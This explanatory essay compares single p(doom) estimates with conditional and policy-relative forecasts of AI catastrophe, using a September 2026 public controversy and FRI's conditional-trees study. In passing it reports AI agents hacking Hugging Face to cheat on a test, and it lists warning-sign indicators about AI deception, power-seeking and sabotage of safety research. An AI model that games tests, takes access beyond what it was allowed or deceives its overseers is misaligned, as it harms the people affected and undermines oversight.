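# Conditional and Policy-Relative Forecasts of Catastrophe, Compared with a Single Probability of Doom

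## What a doom probability says, and what a conditional forecast adds

A probability of doom, or p(doom), is one person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, the term started as an inside joke on rationalist internet forums in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the danger. Surveyed AI researchers give about 14% on average, and individual answers range from 0% to above 99%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that policymakers often resort to such guesses because they have little data or detailed theory.

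A single probability of doom, or p(doom), is a *headline probability*, an unconditional figure for the public or decision-makers that averages over everything people might do about the danger. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of the same catastrophe if a stated event happens. A *policy-relative forecast* consists of two or more forecasts of one outcome under different actions, such as extinction by 2100 with and without a treaty on AI, so that readers can see the difference. Some critics of p(doom) would rather people exchanged policy-relative forecasts, partly because they hope these would lead governments and companies to make more careful choices than a bare percentage does. Whether they would is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from outside AI, in work on nuclear war, epidemics and the climate.

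### Probability as a degree of belief

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. His figure is a frequency that anyone with the same records could check, whereas a p(doom) is a degree of belief, or how confident somebody is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% thinks it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. The rules of probability require a person's beliefs to be consistent (the chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%), but consistent beliefs can still be very wrong.

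The Cosmos Institute essay, which tells Graunt's story, uses the contrast to argue that nobody can test a p(doom). Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earn trust because about 17% of the many events to which they give 17% do happen. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because there is no series of extinctions to compare them with. This is a good objection to anyone who quotes 15% as if it were a measurement, but it proves less than the essay suggests. A minister who must decide whether to allow a large training run has to choose before the evidence is in, and will act on some degree of belief whether or not anyone writes it down. The essay answers that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a number for the next pandemic, by backing several approaches at once, looking for cheap and reversible measures,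 and setting thresholds for observable harm. That is reasonable, but choosing a measure on those grounds still requires a judgment about how much it would help compared with not acting.

A degree of belief must also be about a clearly defined event and time period. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the guesses that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made in 2023. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Any of the three could be called his p(doom). People also use different time periods. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, while many other people mean the next ten years.

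Much of the work on sharper questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, along with "conditional policy forecasts" meant to identify promising policies. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, FRI asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. FRI calls this the *ultimate question* (U), meaning the distant outcome that decision-makers care about.

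### Two advisers with the same headline

Write c for a condition, and P(U|c) for the probability of U given that c happens. The law of total probability connects the conditional forecasts to the headline:

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

A person's overall probability of catastrophe is the average of their probabilities in the two branches, weighted by how likely they think each branch is.

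Suppose a government is considering a slowdown in AI development and asks two advisers for their probability of doom. Adviser A estimates 5% with a slowdown and 25% without one, and gives the slowdown a 25% chance of happening. A's overall probability of doom is therefore 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%. Adviser B estimates 20% with or without a slowdown, so B's overall probability is also 20%, however likely B thinks a slowdown is.

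On A's view, the slowdown removes 20 percentage points of risk and is worth major sacrifices. On B's view, it doesn't reduce the risk at all, and since it has drawbacks, the government should direct its effort elsewhere. Another adviser might oppose the slowdown on safety grounds, fearing that it would restrain the careful companies and hand the lead to the careless ones. If that adviser puts doom at 35% with a slowdown and 15% without, and also gives the slowdown a 25% chance, the overall probability of doom is again 20%. Nobody can recover the two conditional probabilities from the 20% alone, because the equation has three unknowns.

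Suppose A now thinks the slowdown is 75% likely, perhaps after a promising summit. A's headline probability becomes 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10, half what it was, although A has learned nothing new about AI and neither conditional forecast has changed. An official who saw only the headline might conclude that the danger is receding and the slowdown is less urgent. If the government dropped the plan for that reason, A's probability would rise to 25%, above the original 20%.

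A low probability of doom can reflect confidence that people will take a danger seriously. Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argues that an estimate of the chance of extinction by asteroid is lower if it accounts for human activity, because people who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would probably try to do something about it. Two people may both estimate 1%, one because they think the asteroid is small and the other because a rocket is ready to stop it, and they would disagree about whether to cancel the rocket.

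How much this matters depends on who is asking. A government that controls the slowdown has little need to forecast P(c), since it is about to decide the matter itself. It needs to know how much the chance of doom differs between the branches. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, makes this complaint against p(doom) in a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces: "you want action-conditional doom". A private citizen, however, might be able to change the chance of a slowdown by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and the average over branches is a sensible figure to use when deciding how much to save for retirement. The single number is also useful in conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends it as a quick way to sort people who work on AI capabilities: someone who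 answers below 1% has probably not encountered the arguments, while with someone who answers 80% it makes more sense to discuss what a person in their job should do.

Forecasters sometimes report the gap between branches as a *relative risk*, the probability under the condition divided by a baseline probability. The result depends on the baseline, so a relative risk means little unless the baseline is stated. A's slowdown has a relative risk of 0.2 against the branch without it (5% over 25%), 0.25 against A's original headline, and 0.5 against the later headline. The slowdown looks much weaker against the later headline only because A has come to expect it.

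Forecasters can also use the law of total probability to check their own thinking. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert whose first answer for U is 10%. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of U with and without it. Combined, these estimates give U a probability of 13%. Molly does not force the two answers to agree. If thinking about the event changed the expert's mind about U, that is a sign that the event matters to how the expert sees the problem.

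### Warning signs, capability levels and actions

Almost anything can stand in the place of c, and the use of the forecast depends on what does.

A **warning sign** is an event that would change the forecast because of what people would learn from it, such as engineers catching an AI system sabotaging the safety research it was supposed to help with. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to produce forecasting questions about such events and arrange them in branching diagrams that lead to an ultimate question. Officials who have a forecast conditional on a warning sign know what to watch for and roughly how alarmed to be if it occurs, but they need other information to decide what to do about it.

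Other forecasts are conditional on a **level of AI capability**, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work. One commenter on King's post proposes splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Someone who thinks doom requires AGI, and who puts doom at 10% and AGI at 50%, must put doom given AGI at 20%. Another commenter doubts that the split makes the number more reliable, and that seems right, since both factors are still degrees of belief. But people who disagree about p(doom) can use the split to find out whether they disagree about how likely AGI is or how dangerous it would be.

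*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests a stricter version, the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and keeps it separate from the probability of doom all things considered. A reader objects there that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, so the answer may overstate the risk, and people will quote it as a forecast of what will happen. The worry is reasonable, because people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat a conditional forecast.

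A forecast is policy-relative when its condition is a **deliberate action**, such as a slowdown, a treaty, or a safeguard that companies must install. A decision-maker can then try to bring about the difference in risk between the forecast's branches. Useful forecasts often combine conditions. Another commenter under the same post, who thinks about takeover risk constantly, wants the probability of a bad outcome given both some facts about how misaligned AI systems are and some strategy for reducing the risk. The same event can also be a deliberate action for one party and an outside circumstance for another. A company that trains a more capable model has chosen to reach that level of capability, while a regulator in a country with no such company has not.

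Even when its condition is an action, a conditional probability may not measure the action's causal effect, because the fact that a government has acted is also evidence of how bad things already were. Decision markets provide numerical examples of this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same distinction between cause and evidence for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*. He writes that cuts in emissions lowered the risk, whereas better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon changed the assessed risk in a way that was "not causal, but evidential".

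### What has to hold for a forecast to produce caution

*Caution* means choosing an action that lowers the chance of catastrophe but gives up some speed, money or benefit. A company that holds back a finished model for two months of safety testing is being cautious, but one that holds it back because a data centre is late is not.

*Fatalism* is the belief that the outcome cannot be changed, which removes the reason to act. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, writes that "probability of doom" began to frustrate him once he routinely heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, though their own choices could change the outcome. A commenter on King's post blames the missing condition: without it, p(doom) looks like a constant of physics that somebody has measured. These are impressions from people who already disliked the term, and they don't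 establish that the number causes the attitude. They do explain why anyone would expect a policy-relative forecast to help. A fatalist gives the same probability of doom under every measure anyone can name, and a forecast of 5% with a slowdown and 25% without contradicts that outright. (Adviser B need not be a fatalist. B thinks that one particular measure makes no difference, and may have high hopes for another.)

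The claim under test is that policy-relative forecasts steer decision-makers toward caution more reliably than a headline probability does. For a forecast to do so, three things have to hold:

1. The estimated difference between the actions is roughly right.
2. Decision-makers receive the estimate and understand it.
3. The estimate moves them to the safer option.

Accuracy is the hardest of these to establish, because if the slowdown goes ahead, nobody will observe the world without one, where A gave doom a 25% chance. It is easier to find out whether officials received and understood a forecast. They may never read the report, or a minister may mistake "25% without a slowdown" for a prediction that doom has a 25% chance whatever the government does. A minister may also understand the forecast and still choose speed, because voters or a rival country's progress matter more to them. Persuading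 people isn't evidence of accuracy either, since an exaggerated forecast can frighten a government into acting.

A bare "20%" might alarm a government into the same slowdown as a conditional forecast. Showing that the conditional forecast added something therefore requires both a cautious decision that followed it and some reason to think that a single number would have had less effect.

A correct conditional forecast may also show that a cautious measure achieves little. If B is right, the risk is 20% with or without the slowdown, and a government that understands the forecast will drop the plan. Someone who judged forecasts by the number of cautious decisions they led to would count this as a failure, even though the forecast was accurate, the government understood it, and the money can now go to a measure that might work. The same will happen on a smaller scale whenever forecasters compare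 a dozen proposals and find that some prudent-sounding ones barely change the risk.

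## A single number in public: the "more than 10%" warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons on X, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied in support that evening. He leads Anthropic's team on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

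### From a reply on X to a call for a slowdown

By the next day the percentage was in headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) at Fox Business. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views for Coxon's post, and a day later Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million. According to Axios, the figure jarred because 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Some took the post for a blunder and others for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it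 at $2 trillion.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

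*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and he dared the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. By the following Wednesday, the Associated Press was reporting that the industry had split over the idea (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, ABC News, 2026).

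Only some of this was caution in the sense of giving something up to lower the risk. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, and one that postpones a listing gives up money. A company gives up very little by agreeing on X that the frontier needs pacing, and Berkowitz remarks that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" means.

### How much to credit to the number

Amodei writes that he changed his mind over "the last few months", and neither of the two reasons he gives is a probability. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI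 company, for information that would help them cheat on a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei links the phrase "pacing the frontier" in the essay's title to the July open letter of that name. Over 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government in that letter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The letter came before Hubinger's reply, as did Senator Bernie Sanders's push for a ban on superintelligence, which was under way by 3 September, and Altman's public warnings that the technology was entering a dangerous phase.

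Better-known people had also published similar or higher numbers without provoking a week like this one. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk has said 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Amodei's estimate had not moved the companies a year earlier, so a double-digit probability from an insider was not enough on its own. The economist Tim Harford suggests that this post drew a stronger reaction because it came after the Hugging Face hack, or perhaps because of its cheerful exclamation mark.

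The number may still have had an indirect effect, through the public and Congress. Berkowitz places the chief executives' statements in the context of public panic over doom scenarios and a Congress that, 51 days before the midterm elections, thought a crackdown would win votes. He suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Hubinger's reply probably added to that pressure. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation itself. But besides the percentage, Hubinger's reply contained a flat statement that AI could kill everyone and an admission that the company had no plan, so isolating the percentage's effect would take an experiment in which some readers see the reply without it.

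Most likely, the number helped spread a story that a resignation had started and a hack had made believable. Nothing on the public record suggests that Amodei would have acted differently if Hubinger had written 3%. Amodei's own argument for the slowdown is closer to a policy-relative forecast, though it gives no figures. He says an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

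### Different events, different dates

Journalists quoted Hubinger's figure alongside others as if they all measured the same thing. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) notes that people mean different things by "doom" and shows a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland about catastrophic harm more broadly. The most careful figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

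| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next decade | over 10% | none |
| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% | none |
| MIT and Queensland survey | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% | current business path |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | slow AI progress |
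| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | the same | by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% | rapid AI progress |

Hubinger is far more worried than the typical panellist, although his "10% within a decade" and the panel's "10% by 2100" can look similar. If AI kills everyone within a few years, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so Hubinger must give the panel's catastrophe at least the probability he gives to extinction, which is over 10% by about 2036. The median expert gives the catastrophe a probability of 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, even with rapid progress.

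Amodei's 25% is harder to interpret because "really, really badly" could cover outcomes that leave nearly everyone alive, such as a permanent dictatorship. He could give that figure and still think extinction is unlikely.

In the panel's summary, the risk is about five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the medians for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve.

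### What each figure assumes people will do

Hubinger's post, as quoted in the press, includes no assumption about safeguards or policy. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger meant that, his figure is a conditional forecast, and his overall probability is lower as long as he thinks safeguards are possible and useful. If he meant the quoted words literally, the 10% already accounts for the chance that people fix the problem, and the risk without safeguards is higher. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which is several years too early. Both articles appeared within eight days of the post.

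In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord is unusually explicit about what his estimates assume. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at one in ten from AI with goals opposed to ours and one in six from all causes together. These figures assume that people will wake up to the dangers and put serious effort into reducing them, and he says he would have given substantially higher ones for business as usual. He compares humanity to someone heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, who will probably take one out before pulling the trigger. That makes the total risk about one in three if nothing changes. People who quote Ord's estimates as the risk of doing nothing therefore understate his view.

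The survey by MIT and Queensland instead asks about the current business path. Readers can't directly compare the two kinds of figure, though neither choice is wrong. Amodei returned to the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

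### Whether the number has any basis

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on such figures. There are no past cases to count, as the Cosmos Institute essay also argued. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike, though nobody has seen one, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

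They also doubt that a track record could show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Someone who inflates one-in-a-million dangers to 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

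This weakens a figure like Hubinger's less than it might seem. Someone who routinely gave 10% to events with a true probability of 1% would expect ten in every hundred to happen and see about one, so a hundred forecasts would usually be enough to expose the error. The more serious problem is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, but this applies equally to low estimates. An official who calls the risk negligible has no better basis for the claim, and one listener will take "negligible" to mean 1% while another takes it to mean one in a million.

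Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where a government has to justify the burdens it imposes on people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and the people who acted first in September 2026 ran companies.

### What the number is for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of doom to be exactly 10% would still not know where the danger would come from or what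 might stop it.

Getting attention for a subject is a legitimate purpose if it has had too little. Critics deny that extinction has had too little attention. Shendruk thinks the subject distracts people from harms that are already happening, and cites a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a fraud that used deepfakes to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. A percentage alone can't settle that argument. The mainframe story is a good reason to want more than a percentage, but the planners' mistake was to forecast the wrong thing, and a better forecast would have helped them.

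Yudkowsky wants people to state the probability of doom conditional on action. He has also suggested that, instead of asking for a probability, we ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Anyone who answers has to name something people could do. Two people with very different probabilities of doom may also find that they want the same treaty.

The question doesn't specify who is supposed to act, since a treaty among governments and a pact among twenty laboratory heads are both policies. There may be several sufficient policies, in which case none of them is necessary. And since hardly any policy would bring the risk to zero, the meaning of "prevent" depends on how much risk may remain. One person may count a treaty as preventing extinction if it leaves a 10% risk, while another insists on 1%. Once they state their thresholds, they are making policy-relative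 forecasts, and they may as well compare the risk under several policies instead of looking for the smallest one that meets a threshold.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, who wrote the CSET brief of May 2026, objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.

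Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C / (C + N)

A forecaster who says 10% might have C = 0.1, N = 0.9 and I = 0. This person claims to know everything relevant, and belief, probability and plausibility are all 10%. Another forecaster who says 10% might have C = 0.001, N = 0.009 and I = 0.99. This person has almost no evidence either way, so belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.1%. A government might reasonably respond to the first forecast by weighing costs and benefits, and to the second by funding research.

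The difference also matters when an analyst combines experts' estimates, because the percentages alone don't determine the result. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they represent certainty of safety, the experts' doubts reinforce each other, and the usual rule for combining them gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%.

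Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are also attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, that analysts have had less practice with them, and that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give strange results. His formula for probability also leaves out ignorance. If the second forecaster split the unknown 99% evenly between catastrophe and safety, the answer would be about 50% instead of 10%. A government also can't tell from the three numbers what to do, because, like a single probability, they average over everything people might do about AI. An analyst could ask for them separately under each policy, but a minister comparing four policies would then have twelve numbers to read.

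### The case for a headline number

"More than 10% within the next decade" is short enough to remember and repeat. A single number also lets people compare dangers, provided that the event and the date are the same. The Forecasting Research Institute used one definition of catastrophe to ask its panel about the risk from AI and from all causes. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives 15% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% to one from AI. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds assuming rapid progress and roughly 30% assuming slow progress. A government could use such a comparison to decide whether AI deserves as much staff and money as pandemics or nuclear weapons, before it has any particular policy in mind.

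That decision doesn't require a precise figure. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the estimates, agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority if anyone could justify that figure. A 2% risk would also be enough, since people wouldn't board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, but a one-in-a-million risk would not be. At this stage, the decision depends on whether the risk is nearer to one in ten or one in a million, and a headline number is enough to convey that disagreement. Deciding how much to spend is harder, because a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy.

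## Forecasts conditional on warning signs: the AI conditional trees study

A government that takes AI seriously because of a headline probability still has to decide which events to watch for and how worried to be when one happens. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked specialists which events would most change their minds about extinction, and arranged the answers in *conditional trees*. Each fork in a tree is an *indicator*, an earlier event that may or may not happen, and each branch ends in a probability for the ultimate question (U), whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

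The indicators are warning signs rather than policies. McCaslin and colleagues, who published the study in August 2024, did not estimate how much any law or safeguard would reduce the risk. The trees belong to the start of a longer cycle they describe, in which researchers look for informative questions, collect forecasts on them, ask which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost, and take the results to policymakers.

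### From an interview to a forecasting question

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters and 21 were experts on AI or existential risk, whom the team found through its funder and its own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so they were not a cross-section of expert opinion.

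Each interviewee began by giving a probability for U. Under the interview script, interviewers must insist on an all-things-considered figure and refuse conditional answers, such as the common one that the bad outcome is very probable if we do nothing from now on. It seems that some experts gave policy-relative forecasts without prompting, and that interviewers had to steer them back to an unconditional probability because the method needs one as its baseline.

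The interviewees then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate of the probability of extinction. They each chose the best one and said what their estimate would be if it happened. Most then did the same for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

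The ideas that came out of this were too loose to forecast. One expert imagined a "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe, in which AI locks large numbers of people out of some important part of life, for example by blacklisting them. FRI's question writers turned this into five possible events, any one of which would count as the warning shot if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from their assets for a year. In another, they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The finished question leaves out the expert's further condition that society would respond badly.

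The team ended up with 75 questions, too many to forecast carefully. Eight superforecasters therefore spent about a minute on each, while five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The team used these quick judgments to choose eleven of its own questions for closer study, including two picked at random from the bottom half as a check, and later added two more. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven concerned experts also took the survey, but they had less time and saw only three or six questions each, so no question got more than six expert forecasts. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.25% and the experts 16.8%.

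The quick screening worked poorly for the experts. Their stand-ins' ratings of the 2030 questions were roughly the opposite of the experts' own. A question about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, one of the two picked at random, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the questions the team dropped may well have been better than the ones it kept.

### How much a question would teach a forecaster

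A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely, and it has to change the forecast if it happens. But the more likely an indicator is, the less it can raise the forecast. The probability that both the indicator (c) and extinction (U) happen can't exceed the probability of extinction, so P(U|c) × P(c) can't exceed P(U). An event with a 50% chance can therefore at most double someone's probability of extinction, and only an event with a chance of 1% or less can multiply it by a hundred.

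McCaslin and colleagues combine likelihood and size of update in a measure called the *value of information* (VOI):

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question with an old probability p and a new probability q, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

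The divergence is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects, after learning whether c happened, from reporting q instead of p. It is zero if the news does not change the forecast. VOI averages this improvement over the two possible outcomes of c.

A person who is almost certain that AI won't cause extinction has little left to learn, so any question will have a low VOI for that person. To adjust for this, the researchers divide VOI by the *entropy* of U, which measures how uncertain the person is to begin with:

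H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − P(not U) log P(not U)

Entropy is also the improvement in score that the forecaster would expect from an oracle who revealed whether extinction will happen. Dividing the question's VOI by the entropy therefore gives its share of the maximum possible VOI. A share of 5% means the forecaster expects to learn a twentieth as much from the question as from the oracle.

One superforecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.1% and the lockout question a probability of 0.5%. If the lockout happened, this person's probability of extinction would rise to 10%. The calculation, with logarithms to base 2, goes as follows:

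1. Without a lockout, the probability of extinction is (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995, or about 0.05%. In other words, half of this person's extinction risk runs through the lockout.
2. The divergence is about 0.529 if the lockout happens (10% against 0.1%) and about 0.00022 if it doesn't (0.05% against 0.1%).
3. VOI is 0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.00022, or about 0.00286.
4. The entropy of a 0.1% probability is about 0.0114, so the question's share of the maximum is 0.00286 / 0.0114, or about 25%.

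McCaslin and colleagues report the same figure. More than 90% of the value comes from a branch to which the forecaster gives a 0.5% chance. A forecaster who also started at 0.1%, but gave the lockout an 18% chance and would only double their probability of extinction if it happened, would get a share of about 1%.

VOI measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not how much they should. If a forecaster misunderstands how AI might go wrong, the events that would most change that person's forecast may be poor indicators of the actual risk. The forecasters also found the task hard. Their first answers often broke the rule that P(U|c) × P(c) can't exceed P(U), so the survey prompted them to reconsider.

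### What the two groups would watch for

The researchers compared their interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Among questions due by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if there were no real difference). Among questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). The best popular question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence. It scored 0.28% of the maximum, compared with 6.34% for the best interview question.

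This comparison probably overstates the value of the interviews. The team had kept many of its own questions because they did well in the screening, but it chose the comparison questions for their popularity on forecasting sites, whose users mostly aren't looking for early signs of extinction. The screening may have given the team's questions only a small advantage, since the superforecasters' quick and careful VOI ratings of the 2030 questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). But such a low correlation also raises doubts about the ratings. For example, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep-learning revenue in the quick round gave answers that implied a VOI of zero, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful round.

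The table shows some of the leading indicators. The baseline for each relative risk is the forecaster's own headline probability, P(U).

| Indicator | Deadline | Relative risk, superforecasters | Share of maximum VOI | Relative risk, experts | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 23.2 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
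| AI locks many people out of their assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 13.4 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| A panel judges that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
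| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 3.2 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 1.3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 10.2% |

The superforecasters mostly looked for concrete harm as a warning sign. The experts cared more about whether anyone was solving the alignment problem. Their most informative question, with 14.7% of the maximum, was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI in 2070. They found the questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum on average, against 0.63%, p = .043). This is awkward for a government, because the people most worried about AI don't expect to learn much from these signs by 2030.

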